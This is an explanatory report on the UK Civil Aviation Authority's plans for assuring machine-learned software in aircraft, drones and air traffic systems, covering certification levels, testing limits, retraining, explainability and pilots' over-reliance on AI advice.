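# How the UK Civil Aviation Authority proposes to assure machine learning in safety-critical aviation systems

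## Why machine-learned software is hard to approve for aviation

The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the United Kingdom's aviation regulator, decides whether the design of a new aircraft or new aircraft equipment is safe enough to fly. Manufacturers now want to use machine learning (ML) in that equipment. ML software learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. It can do jobs that hand-written code does badly, such as finding a runway in a camera image, but it fits poorly with the methods aviation uses to show that software is safe. The CAA is still working out how to address this. Its *Enabling Safe AI-Driven Innovation in UK Aviation* (2026), a letter from its chair to three ministers, gives early 2027 as the planned date for initial regulatory guidance on AI.

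### The CAA and the two regimes

According to the CAA's *Roles and responsibilities*, Parliament set up the CAA in 1972 as an independent specialist regulator, and charges on the industry pay for most of its work. The Department for Transport's *The Civil Aviation Authority Public Corporation Framework Document* lists its remit as safety, airspace, security compliance, consumer rights, economic regulation and spaceflight.

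Before the UK left the EU's aviation system, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certified aircraft designs on its behalf. The CAA took over that role on 1 January 2021, as EASA told applicants with projects in progress, and re-established its own design certification capability. The legal basis is Article 77 of the EU aviation law that the UK kept, in a chapter still headed *Chapter V The European Union Aviation Safety Agency*. Under it the CAA sets the "certification basis" for each new design (the requirements the design must meet), oversees the organisations that design and build aircraft, and acts on safety problems found in service. The UK and the EU both still accept EASA design certificates that were valid on 31 December 2020, as the CAA explains, and the UK's technical specifications are based on EASA's.

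The CAA can oversee a learned component through airworthiness certification, which covers the product's design, and through safety management, which covers the organisation that uses it. For certification, the applicant must show that the product meets the certification basis before it enters service, and the CAA must formally find that it does. For safety management, airlines and air traffic providers must run a safety management system, a continuing process of identifying hazards, assessing risks, putting controls in place and checking that the controls work.

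For a runway-recognition camera on an airliner, the manufacturer would need approval for the design, and the airline would then have to decide how to train its crews, at which airports they may rely on the camera, and how to handle reports of odd behaviour. An ML tool that helps controllers sequence arrivals is not part of an aircraft design, so its approval depends mainly on the air traffic provider's own case that the change to its service is safe. The conflict with machine learning is easiest to see in airworthiness, where the methods for software are most exact.

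### How engineers assure conventional airborne software

A simple example is a warning that sounds if the aircraft is below 500 feet and the landing gear is not down. Engineers start with a functional hazard assessment, in which they ask what would happen if the function failed or misbehaved, and grade the result. The scale below follows *AC 25.1309-1B*, US Federal Aviation Administration guidance that closely parallels the European text. The last column gives the software level that normally goes with each grade.

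| Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million or less | B |
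| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less | A |

The grade determines the development assurance level, which sets how rigorous the development must be. Development assurance means all the planned work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in the requirements, design and code. The FAA explains that exhaustive testing can give this confidence for a simple system, but a complex one may have too many states to test, or states that cannot all be listed. Regulators therefore accept a disciplined development process as a substitute for complete testing.

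The level depends on what the software is used for. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes a small neural network that identifies which lamp is connected to an aircraft's computers. The network is at level D when used for cabin lighting, but the same approach needs level A for emergency lighting.

DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software, also requires traceability. Developers write down what the software must do, break that into more detailed requirements, and link each piece of code to the requirement it serves. The links run both ways, so they show which requirements have no code yet and which code serves no requirement.

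Finally, the developers test the software against its requirements and measure how much of the code the tests ran. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also take every decision both ways. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The gear warning has two conditions, height and gear position, and three tests are enough to show this: low with the gear up (warning), high with the gear up (silence), and low with the gear down (silence). If some code has not run after all the requirement-based tests, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

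### What training does to each step

An ML model is a mathematical function with a fixed structure and adjustable numbers called parameters. For the runway camera, the function takes in a picture and outputs, for example, the positions of the runway's four corners. Developers collect many pictures in which people have marked the correct corners. The training program runs the model on some of these pictures, measures how far its answers are from the marks, and works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the error. It then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error and repeats the process, often millions of times. The result is a long list of numbers that no person chose, and a reviewer cannot look up what any of them means.

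The hazard assessment still works fairly well for machine-learned software, because it considers what a function does before anyone looks at how it works inside. For example, a false runway position near the ground could be catastrophic if an automatic landing system steers by the camera alone, but may be graded less severe if the camera only assists a pilot who already has the runway in view.

Machine-learned software is hard to approve because of the kind of fault it can have. The FAA guidance defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part "no longer functions as intended". It classes a mistake in requirements or design as an error, which may cause failures but is not itself a failure. A network can mistake a taxiway for a runway at dusk even though nothing in it has broken and every multiplication is correct. Adding a second copy does not help, because both copies make the same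 mistake when they see the same picture. Even two different networks may make the same mistakes if they learned from the same photographs. The guidance counts multiple failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. The rule for large aeroplanes, paragraph 25.1309 in the set that begins with EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, does not allow a single failure to lead to catastrophe.

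An applicant can still assign level A to the camera software and carry out every level A activity. Those activities catch mistakes people make when writing requirements and code. Here they would give strong confidence that the program multiplies the right numbers in the right order, but very little confidence that the software can use them to find runways. Luettig and colleagues observe that the certification process assumes that humans designed the system.

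Machine learning weakens traceability most. No series of smaller requirements connects the requirement "locate the runway" to a model's several million parameters, and nobody can point to the parameter that deals with wet tarmac. Luettig and colleagues say that the data specify the behaviour. If the training pictures contain no snow-covered runways, the omission is as harmful as a missing requirement, but there is no requirements document in which a reviewer might notice it.

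*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a conference paper from the University of the Witwatersrand, similarly argues that ML makes requirements less absolute and verification probabilistic. The paper also describes AI as non-deterministic, which is too broad, because a frozen model, one that does not change in service, gives the same answer to the same picture every time. Such a model is still hard to verify because knowing its answer to one picture does not help much in predicting its answer to the next.

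That is also why testing is much less effective. For the gear warning, a tester can treat all heights from 0 to 499 feet as one group and test only a few, because the code handles them identically. But a picture of one million pixels, each with 256 possible shades of grey, can take 256 to the power of one million forms, a number with about 2.4 million digits. Nearly all of those are noise that no camera will ever record, but there are still far too many realistic pictures to test. Nothing in the code shows which of them can be grouped, so a tester cannot tell from it whether low sun or a smear on the lens would change the answer.

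Coverage measurement fails for neural networks. The program that runs a network consists mostly of loops that multiply, add and compare the result with a threshold. A single photograph is enough to run practically every line and produce results on both sides of the threshold. Coverage would be just as high for a network trained on mislabelled pictures.

These difficulties also affect critical uses. Luettig and colleagues charted applications from 70 articles on AI in aerospace by criticality and complexity, and found a cluster of computer-vision uses that scored high on both. The vision tasks they discuss include runway detection.

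### Why testing alone cannot fill the gap

If the process no longer supplies the confidence, one might hope to get it by flying the camera for long enough. The arithmetic is short. Suppose that dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a system with rate λ would have had at most a 5% chance of achieving it:

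e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3.0 / λ

For a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, T is about 3 billion hours, or roughly 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to accumulate those hours. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

The calculation also assumes, generously, that failures are independent, test conditions match those of real service, someone notices every failure, and the software stays the same throughout. Retraining produces a new model, so the count of hours starts again unless there is an argument for carrying the old hours over. A million simulated aircraft would complete the hours in about four months, but the claim would then depend on the simulator reproducing the rare scenes that matter, and nobody has shown that it does.

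The required hours are more manageable for less severe conditions. A major failure condition, at one in 100,000 per hour, needs about 300,000 flight hours, which a hundred airliners would log in a year if each flew 3,000 hours.

The one-in-a-billion figure is a limit per flight hour on each catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft, not a failure rate that software must achieve. According to EASA, past records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe causes, and aircraft systems caused about 10% of these. One per ten million hours was therefore a reasonable ceiling for all system-caused accidents in a new design. The rule-makers then assumed, "arbitrarily" in EASA's word, that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the ceiling equally among them.

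The figure therefore applies to one catastrophic failure condition of the aircraft's systems, averaged over flight hours, and not to a piece of code. Responding to an objection from Airbus, EASA explained that for development errors, "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the development process, such as level A. Conventional flight software has never had to pass a three-billion-hour test, so it would be unfair to demand one of a neural network. But the development process provides much weaker assurance for a trained network than for conventional software, and testing alone can't make up the difference for catastrophic failure conditions because it would take too many hours.

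### The two challenges that the CAA names

The CAA's *Strategy for Regulating AI and Advanced Automation in Aerospace* (2024) identifies "assuring the robustness of AI-based software" as one of two regulatory challenges. As software becomes more sophisticated, it is harder to check how it reaches its decisions and to prove that it will operate safely in all scenarios. If a system keeps learning in service, its safety controls must also remain effective as it changes. The CAA says that the methods for establishing trust, including verification, testing and explainability, are not yet mature for most aerospace applications of AI.

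The other challenge is how people and AI work together. The CAA notes that an engineer on a 1960s airliner monitored and managed the fuel throughout the flight, whereas a modern pilot leaves nearly all of that to a system. AI extends this shift to tasks that depend on perception and judgement. A pilot who used to search for the runway would now supervise a camera that searches for it, and might accept its answer too readily. EASA requires cockpit equipment to behave in a way that is "predictable and unambiguous" to the crew and to let them intervene. Predictable behaviour is hard to guarantee for a network whose mistakes follow no pattern a pilot could learn.

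Both challenges affect the hazard assessment. The FAA guidance allows an applicant to count the crew's ability to recognise and respond to a failure as reducing its severity, provided that the crew have the means and time to do so and the applicant does not use this ability as a substitute for sound design. A manufacturer might therefore classify the false detection of a runway as a major hazard rather than a catastrophic one, arguing that the pilot will see the error and go around. The software's assurance level then depends on pilots still noticing an error after seeing the camera system identify runways correctly many times.

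## How the CAA proposes to accept systems that contain machine learning

The CAA (2024) described its intended route to approval in its November 2024 strategy, which is a plan for the regulator's own work and places no duties on applicants. A manufacturer seeking approval for a runway camera today still has to meet the ordinary airworthiness rules, and the strategy mostly explains how the CAA intends to apply and adapt them. The CAA is further along with drones, because it already has rules for them that require more evidence for riskier flights.

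### Approving the system and its function

The CAA says it is "unlikely to certify specific AI algorithms or models directly". It will instead look at the software systems that contain them and at what those systems are for, as it does with other software.

For the runway camera, the system includes the lens, the computer, the trained network, any code that checks the network's output, and the display or autopilot that receives the result. Its function might be to give the crew a second estimate of the runway's position in daylight. The applicant would have to show that the whole system performs this function safely.

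This makes sense because the danger depends on what the network is used for, as with the network that identifies cabin lamps. It also lets other parts of the system limit the network's mistakes. Suppose hand-written code compares the network's runway position with the surveyed position in a navigation database, and blanks the display if the two differ by more than 20 metres. Engineers can verify that code by conventional methods. As long as the navigation data are sound, the crew will never see an error much larger than 20 metres, however unusual the image the network receives.

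The approach helps less when nothing else on board can check the network. If the camera is there to detect vehicles on the runway, no database can confirm what the network reports, and safety depends on how often it misses a vehicle. The assessor then has to examine the model closely, even though the approval formally covers the system. The CAA has settled what an approval would cover, but not how much an applicant must prove about the model.

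The approach also has a commercial cost, because a supplier could not sell a vision model to ten manufacturers under one general approval. Each manufacturer would have to make the case for its own installation, although it could reuse much of the supplier's test data.

System Theoretic Process Analysis, one of the research topics the CAA lists, suits this way of working. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers, human and automatic, and ask which commands would be dangerous if a controller gave, omitted or mistimed them. They can therefore find hazards that don't involve a broken part, such as a misread picture.

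### Existing rules first

The CAA plans to use existing regulation wherever possible, and to amend policy, guidance and acceptable means of compliance before it seeks new law. An acceptable means of compliance is a published method that the regulator has agreed in advance to accept as meeting a rule, so the rule itself can stay general. For example, paragraph 25.1309 sets out how safe an aircraft's systems must be, and regulators accept DO-178C as a way of showing this for software. If an industry body wrote an equivalent standard for trained networks, the CAA could accept that too, without Parliament having to act.

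In its *Growth Duty report 2026*, published in July, the CAA (2026) complains that even minor updates to the safety framework take several years because the framework sits in detailed legislation. A bill then before Parliament could save years by letting the CAA make technical regulations itself, within a framework agreed with the government. The CAA expected that the bill could become law in 2027.

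But the CAA concedes in its strategy that few current standards suit the next generation of AI. It does not intend to write new ones itself, but will send experts to the bodies that do and keep a map of which standards are relevant to which of its rules. How quickly it can accept these systems therefore depends partly on committees it does not run. Many of these committees work internationally, and the CAA expects that some requirements of the EU's AI Act may reach British products through their standards.

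The CAA can also gather experience before the rules are ready. The Department for Transport has amended the law to let the CAA exempt companies from certain safety requirements in more circumstances, including tests of new types of aircraft.

The CAA thinks that AI may not need new primary legislation, but that highly autonomous aircraft very likely will. In 2023, the CAA and the Department for Transport appointed the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, to examine the rules on autonomy in aviation.

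### Frozen models and online learning

The strategy divides ML systems by whether their models change in service. A frozen model does not, though developers may retrain it offline on data collected in service. With online learning, the model keeps adjusting its parameters while it operates.

The CAA calls frozen systems deterministic and online learning systems non-deterministic. It argues that a frozen system is predictable "under certain conditions and assumptions", and that a predictable system is much more likely to be provably safe. Industry, foreign regulators and standards bodies told the CAA that they too are focusing on deterministic systems, which the CAA considers reasonable. It has not ruled out online learning, but says that the continuing assurance of such software is "yet to be determined".

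The two labels are not quite accurate. A system is deterministic if the same input and internal state always give the same output. An online learner can meet that definition, since two copies that start with the same parameters and receive the same data in the same order can end up identical. A frozen network may not meet it, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them can change the result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 10^16 and then subtracting 10^16 gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. A processor that splits a network's additions among many cores may do them in a different order each time, and so give slightly different outputs for the same image.

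Approval depends on the aircraft running the same software that the applicant tested, and freezing the model's parameters ensures that it does. A model that keeps learning in service may have different parameters within days of passing its tests, and two aircraft in the same fleet may end up with different models. Freezing also helps after an accident, because investigators who have the recorded input can rerun the same model and reproduce the error.

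It does not make the answers right. Take a deliberately simple model that estimates the distance to a runway from how wide the runway looks. A runway 45 metres wide, seen from d kilometres away, spans an angle of about 45/d thousandths of a radian. Suppose the developers took every training picture from between 1 and 1.5 kilometres, where the angle runs from 45 down to 30, and training produced this line:

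distance in kilometres = 2.5 − angle / 30

At 1.25 kilometres the angle is 36 and the model outputs 1.3 kilometres, which is 50 metres out. At 3 kilometres the angle is 15 and the model outputs 2.0 kilometres, which is 1 kilometre short, and it will make the same error every time it is given that angle.

A check that rejects unusual angles would catch that case, but it would miss a runway only 30 metres wide seen from 0.8 kilometres. That runway spans 37.5 thousandths of a radian, well inside the range of the training pictures, yet the model puts it 1.25 kilometres away, 450 metres too far. Real networks have millions of parameters where this model has two, but they can make the same kind of mistake. Assurance therefore depends mostly on the CAA's "conditions and assumptions". A frozen model is usefully predictable only where its inputs resemble its training data in the ways that matter,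 and the applicant has to show where that is.

A frozen model also cannot adapt when airports replace their lamps or repaint their markings, or as lenses age. The manufacturer will eventually want to retrain it, and it is not clear what approval the new version would need. The closest guidance is in the CAA's drone rules.

### How the drone rules scale evidence to risk

UK drone law places flights that carry more than minor risk but do not need full aircraft certification in the Specific Category, and their operators need an authorisation from the CAA. At the end of March 2026, 2,196 operators had one, according to the CAA's *The UK Civil Aviation Authority 2025 to 2026 Annual Report and Accounts* (2026). Each applicant must assess the risks of the planned operation, and the CAA must judge whether the proposed safeguards are robust enough. The CAA (2025) told drone operators that from 23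 April 2025 the UK Specific Operations Risk Assessment (UK SORA) would be an acceptable means of compliance with the duty to assess risk.

The CAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Operations in UK Airspace* (2025), volume CAP 722K, outlines the method. The operator scores the risk to people on the ground and to other aircraft, taking account of measures that reduce those risks. The two scores give a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL) from 1, the lowest risk, to 6. The SAIL determines which requirements apply and whether the operator must meet each at low, medium or high robustness. Robustness combines integrity, meaning how good a safeguard is, with assurance, meaning how well the applicant has proved it.

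An operator who buys a drone off the shelf rarely has the design data to prove much. CAP 722K therefore offers designers an optional certificate, the SAIL Mark. The designer submits evidence to an assessment body that the CAA has approved, the body advises the CAA, and the CAA decides whether to grant the certificate. Operators can then rely on it in their own applications. The demands on the designer rise with the level:

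| SAIL | Usual robustness | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Low | The designer submits all the evidence, but the assessor routinely checks only the collision-avoidance measures and three other safety objectives, where they apply |
| 3 and 4 | Medium | The designer must supply scheduled maintenance instructions, and needs a new certificate after any change to the manufacturing process |
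| 5 and 6 | High | The CAA can also require recurring audits of manufacturing |

The certificate covers a complete configuration rather than a single component, as in the AI strategy's approach. The chapters of CAP 722K on assessment and modification do not mention machine learning, so a designer whose aircraft has a trained network on board follows the same steps as any other designer.

This is quite permissive at the low levels. An assessor could keep evidence about a neural network on a SAIL 2 drone on file without anyone examining it in detail. The justification is that the operation is already low-risk, because a light drone over empty fields can do little harm even if its software is poor. That reasoning holds as long as whatever keeps the risk low does not depend on the network. If the drone stays over the fields only because a network recognises the boundary, the score rests on the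 assumption that the network works, which is what the applicant ought to prove.

At the high levels, by contrast, the scale requires strong evidence but doesn't specify what would count as strong evidence for a trained network. The SAIL measures the risk of the operation, not how hard the software is to verify, so two drones of the same size on the same route would need the same robustness even if one ran conventional code and the other a trained network.

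Amazon's delivery trial in Darlington shows how restrictions on the operation can make up for uncertainty about a single function. According to the CAA, the service began in early 2026, with up to ten flights an hour carrying packages of less than 2.3 kilograms within 12 kilometres of a warehouse. Before a delivery, the drone scans the ground with cameras and radar, and aborts if it detects people, animals or obstacles such as garden furniture. The CAA does not say whether the drone uses machine learning to detect them, but developers use it for this sort of task.

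Detection is one of several protections that keep the flight safe. A temporary restriction keeps other aircraft away unless air traffic control is coordinating them, the drone has backups for its critical systems, and a remote pilot can call it back at any time. The trial began with one person watching each drone, but Amazon is due to move to one person watching several. That will weaken one of the protections, so either the detection will need to be more reliable or the CAA will need better evidence that it is already reliable enough. Amazon is supplying data from the trial, which the CAA intends to use in later approvals and policy.

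### What a retrained model would need

Drone law requires an operator to apply for an updated authorisation after any "significant change" but does not define the term. CAP 722L, a second volume of the CAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Operations in UK Airspace* (2025), gives a test. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on the authorisation or on the safeguards the CAA accepted. Any other change is major, and a major technical change requires a new application.

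The operator classifies a change by answering ten questions, such as whether it raises the ground risk, alters the SAIL or weakens the evidence for a safety objective. If any answer is yes, the change is major. If all the answers are no and the change is a software update from the drone's designer, the operator doesn't have to tell the CAA. An update from anyone else is likely to be major.

Suppose a designer retrains the network that detects people below a delivery drone and sends the new parameters to operators. The drone weighs the same and flies the same routes, so the answer to most of the questions is clearly no. The last question, whether the evidence for any safety objective has become weaker, is hard to answer because that evidence came from tests of the old parameters. Training the network to recognise people under umbrellas may have made it worse at recognising children, and the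 operator cannot find out without the designer's test results.

A SAIL Mark certificate is valid only for the configuration it names, so the designer also has to classify each change. If the change is major, the designer applies for a new certificate. Otherwise, the designer keeps the existing one and should notify the CAA. The designer can reuse earlier evidence where possible.

These rules treat trained parameters like any other software. "No appreciable effect" is easy enough to apply to a corrected menu label, but much harder to apply when every parameter has changed slightly. Although the modification rules do not require it, a designer could make the test workable by setting in advance how many results may get worse, and in which situations, and then running the old and new versions on the same large set of test pictures.

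A change that the authorisation already envisages does not count as a modification. The CAA's example is swapping one payload for another when the authorisation lists both. An applicant could try the same with retraining, by describing the procedure, the data checks and the pass marks at the start and asking the CAA to authorise any version that meets them. The CAA has not said whether it would agree to this, which would mean judging the process that produces the models more than each model.

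Software updates can cause trouble even without machine learning. In a safety notice, the CAA (2025) reported that badly handled updates may have contributed to drones going out of control, and it recommended a test flight after every update. A test flight is a good way to catch a faulty installation, but it is unlikely to reveal that a retrained network now fails to detect one child in a thousand.

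### Uncrewed aircraft that need certification

The SAIL Mark applies only in the Specific Category. The riskiest operations, such as carrying passengers without a pilot on board, fall in the Certified Category, where the aircraft needs a design certificate, much as an airliner does. The Law Commission found a gap in the UK's arrangements for certifying uncrewed aircraft in this category. A company that wanted a trained network to control such an aircraft would therefore be unsure what requirements the aircraft had to meet, and would have no agreed way to show that the network met them.

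The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets minimum standards for national regulators, has extended its airworthiness standards to remotely piloted aircraft. The extension, in Amendment 108 to Annex 8 of ICAO's founding convention, became applicable on 26 November 2026. ICAO standards are addressed to states, so a manufacturer still needs national rules under which to apply for approval.

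The Law Commission published its final report in May 2026, and the CAA's strategy is to assess the recommendations between 2026 and 2028. According to the CAA's growth report, the government has asked the CAA to improve SORA during 2026/27, develop options for mutual recognition of drone assessments, and test a "Light UAS Certificate" with British operators.

### The timetable

The CAA began by consulting the industry through a survey in February 2024 and a workshop the following month, according to *CAA's Response to Emerging AI-Enabled Automation* (CAA, 2024), the framework paper that accompanies the strategy. A separate document, CAP3022, summarises the results.

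The strategy sets out three phases named after stages of a flight, but dates them inconsistently. Its summary puts "Pre-flight Checks" in 2024–25, "Taxi" in 2025–26 and "Take-off" in 2026–28. Its fifth chapter puts the pre-flight phase in 2025–26 and combines the other two in 2026–28. Both versions place the review of existing regulations and the preparation of new rules in 2026–28. According to the fifth chapter, the CAA hopes to do the later work, depending on funding and the pace of developments.

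Ministers wrote to the CAA on 28 January 2026 to press for faster progress. The CAA's chair replied on 9 February that the board had made the adoption of AI in aerospace a strategic priority for the year. Talks with industry and other regulators would end in September 2026, ahead of the guidance planned for early 2027. On its web page about AI, the CAA describes two programmes meant to prepare for this. One maps where aviation uses AI and what new risks it brings. The other looks for gaps and overlaps between the CAA's rules, those of other British regulators and those of other countries.

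In July 2026 the CAA kept to much the same dates. It promised to update its survey of AI technology by September and to publish the guidance by the end of March 2027, when the 2026/27 financial year ends. In August its website still listed the 2024 survey, *AI in Aviation*, as current.

The guidance will therefore come before most of the regulatory review, and the CAA says it will build on existing frameworks. It can explain how current rules apply to a trained network, and perhaps which evidence the CAA finds persuasive, but it cannot add requirements that the law lacks. Until it is published, applicants have the existing rules and the CAA's advisory service for innovators, which also runs supervised trials. The CAA plans separate guidance for each of its functions "as appropriate", so a runway camera manufacturer and an air traffic provider with a tool for sequencing arrivals may receive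 different guidance.

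## Explainability and human oversight

Until the CAA publishes its guidance, the best indication of what it will want applicants to explain is *Building Trust in AI* (CAA, 2024), a short document numbered CAP2970. It contains five principles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, drew up the first version. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology then proposed a similar set for all British regulators, and the CAA adapted those for aviation:

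- **Safety, security and robustness.** The system meets a stated level of safety, resists tampering and copes with changing conditions.
- **Transparency and explainability.** Organisations make clear when, how and why they use AI, and can explain its decisions in the detail and time that the risk calls for.
- **Fairness and bias.** The system obeys the law and does not discriminate. An air traffic system, for example, should not let one airline monopolise the airspace.
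- **Accountability and governance.** Organisations answer for the system throughout its life.
- **Contestability and redress.** People can dispute a harmful outcome.

The CAA expects its own departments to use these when they write or amend policy. They are not rules, and the CAA does not expect an overarching AI requirement for aviation.

### The two operational examples

The CAA applies the principles to four imagined systems. Two do office work for the regulator. The other two are a detect-and-avoid system, which spots other aircraft and steers a drone clear of them, and an automated air traffic management system.

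Both would have to meet target levels for collision risk and for loss of separation, which means aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow. They would have to go on meeting them as weather, visibility and traffic change. The air traffic system would also have to put those targets ahead of getting more aircraft through the airspace, and cope with aircraft that stray in or ignore its instructions. On transparency, the CAA asks for different things:

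| | Detect-and-avoid on a drone | Automated air traffic management |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | The manufacturer can describe how the system works in every operating mode | The air traffic provider documents where the system works alone or alongside controllers, how autonomous it is and what hazards it brings |
| During use | The remote pilot and operator can learn when, how and why the drone manoeuvres, in real time | A person can follow the system well enough to supervise it and step in by exception |
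| Afterwards | The remote pilot and operator can get the same explanation in retrospect | Users can look up the instructions it issued |
| Records | Detections and manoeuvring decisions | All observations, calculations, instructions and responses |

The CAA's notes on contestability help to clarify what counts as a decision. The CAA wants people to be able to contest an outcome, such as a climb and a 35-degree left turn to avoid a collision. Software that adjusts an aircraft's control surfaces every nanosecond produces a billion outputs a second, too many for anyone to dispute one by one. Likewise, a remote pilot needs a reason for the turn, but not for each movement of a control surface.

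Recording "all calculations" would be impractical for a large network. A network that updates 20 times a second, with 10 million multiplications per update, would produce 200 million intermediate numbers a second, or nearly 3 terabytes an hour at four bytes each. If the model is frozen, recording the inputs, the model version and any internal state is enough, because rerunning the model recovers the rest almost exactly.

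The CAA says that giving an AI system a role should not change existing legal responsibilities. For the drone, it should be clear in advance who is accountable for a collision. For air traffic management (ATM), the CAA wants procedures that assign accountability for a hazardous incident to the human operator, the flight crew or "the ATM system itself". Software can't pay compensation or lose a licence, so in practice the last option has to mean the air traffic provider or the manufacturer, but the CAA does not say which.

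### What supervisors, investigators and engineers need to know

Suppose a drone flying at 30 metres per second meets a light aircraft flying towards it at 60. They close at 90 metres per second, so if the drone detects the aircraft 2 kilometres away, they will meet in about 22 seconds. If the drone needs 10 seconds to get clear, its remote pilot has 12 seconds to read an explanation, judge it and act. In that time, the pilot could use little more than "Aircraft ahead, same height, turning right".

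Air traffic controllers often have more time, but they may not want an explanation at the time. According to *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025), a preliminary study, controllers mostly want explanations when they have to document a decision or write a report. They are less likely to look for one when the AI's advice matches their own plan. This saves time, but if the controller and the AI have both overlooked the same aircraft, the controller will probably not ask for an explanation.

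An accident investigator has months to work and can rerun a frozen model with the sun in a different place or the cloud removed. The investigator needs to know what the system detected, what it decided and what it showed the remote pilot, since a misleading display may have contributed to the accident. The CAA's list of drone records covers detections and decisions but not what the pilot was shown. The Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* (2026) recommends compulsory flight data recorders for autonomous drones and autonomous vertical take-off aircraft.

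The engineer who assesses the system for approval has to judge how it will perform in future encounters. An explanation of one decision is weak evidence about the next, but it can reveal a flaw in what the network has learned. For example, if every training picture of an aircraft had blue sky behind it, an explanation tool might show that the network was responding to the sky. The engineer would then know to ask for tests with aircraft against cloud and hillsides.

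### Refusing a system that nobody can explain

The CAA writes that it "may be proposed" that a high-risk system "will not be approved for use" if it is not sufficiently explainable or transparent. This is a suggestion about future policy, and the CAA has not defined "high degree of risk" or "sufficiently". Under the existing airworthiness rules, the CAA would more naturally refuse approval because the applicant had not shown that the system is safe, with the missing explanation as one of the reasons.

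A strict ban on networks nobody can explain could make flying more dangerous. If a hand-written collision-avoidance program failed in one encounter in 1,000 and an unexplainable network failed in one in 10,000, rejecting the network would mean ten times as many failures. But the network's failure rate is hard to verify. About 30,000 simulated encounters without a failure would support the one-in-10,000 figure with 95% confidence, but only for encounters like the simulated ones. Explanations are most useful for finding where real encounters differ from simulated ones, so the case for requiring them is strongest when the test conditions may not represent those in service.

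A ban also relies on the explanations being true. Many tools for explaining neural networks leave the model as it is and estimate afterwards which inputs mattered, often by changing an input and observing the output. This can mislead even when the rule is simple enough to write down. For example, a drone might be programmed to turn if either its camera or its radar shows an aircraft. When both do, the drone still turns if the tool blanks either one alone, so the test suggests that neither sensor mattered. Another common method adds the inputs in every possible order and averages what each contributes, which gives each sensor half the credit. Neither result shows the pilot that either sensor alone would have been enough. A real network has no written rule to compare the explanation with, so an error like this is much harder to spot.

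Designers can avoid part of the problem by dividing the work between a neural network and hand-written code. If the network only locates the other aircraft and the code decides when to turn, the system can report the exact reason for a turn, such as a predicted miss distance of 150 metres when the minimum is 300. Only the detection still needs an estimated explanation. A single network that turns camera images directly into manoeuvres cannot provide such an exact reason. Because the CAA intends to approve whole systems, it could give credit for the divided design.

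The CAA says that its demands for explainability will be proportionate to risk, and that what it accepts will change as people develop new ways to explain complex models. This is sensible for low-risk systems, where a rough explanation may be enough. It helps less with high-risk systems, which need the most reliable explanations, because the CAA itself says that the methods are immature for most aerospace uses. The CAA also says that the degree of transparency depends on how complex the software is. It has not said what happens when a system is too complex to be explained as fully as its risk requires, except that it may refuse to accept the system.

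### How supervision changes the human's job

In its strategy, the CAA calls human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and procedures, a future "cornerstone" of regulating AI. It expects to focus more on the human's role, and plans to assess situational awareness, trust and loss of skill. So far these are research topics, and the CAA has not set pass criteria for them.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes an air traffic control AI that predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead and recommends conflict-free routes, so that controllers no longer have to simulate the flights in their heads. But the AI may solve one conflict and create another, or lack information that the controller has. A controller who has stopped working out where each aircraft is going is less able to notice such problems, and after a few years may no longer be able to work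 it out quickly.

Both too much and too little trust in a system are problems for the regulator. The CAA observes that people will only disengage from a system once they trust it, that this trust brings a risk of automation bias, and that fatal incidents have eroded trust in automated functions before. A supervisor has to trust the system enough to leave it alone while still checking it. According to *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, automation can make people cross-check information less often, but autopilots have also reduced fatigue and made flying safer. Less checking therefore does not always mean more danger overall.

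### An experiment on over-reliance among pilots

*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tested pilots on choosing an airport to divert to. It compared four groups of eight pilots, one without AI and three with different forms of AI support. In one scenario, the AI recommended Hanover, which the company also preferred but pilots should have avoided. The researchers wanted to see whether pilots would consider traffic at all.

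One of the eight pilots without AI chose Hanover. In the three groups with AI, six, four and three did. The groups are small, and the researchers compared each with the unaided pilots using a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which gives the chance of a gap at least this large if the AI made no difference. The chance is about 2% for the group with six, 14% for the group with four and 28% for the group with three. The first result is fairly persuasive, though less so after allowing for three comparisons. The other two could easily be luck.

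In another scenario, 30 of the 32 pilots chose Paris Charles de Gaulle, which was also the system's top recommendation. Similar agreement in an airline's records would not show whether its crews were thinking for themselves. Only their responses to bad recommendations can show that, so an applicant would have to test crews with deliberately bad recommendations in a simulator.

Experiments outside aviation have found larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. To build confidence, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

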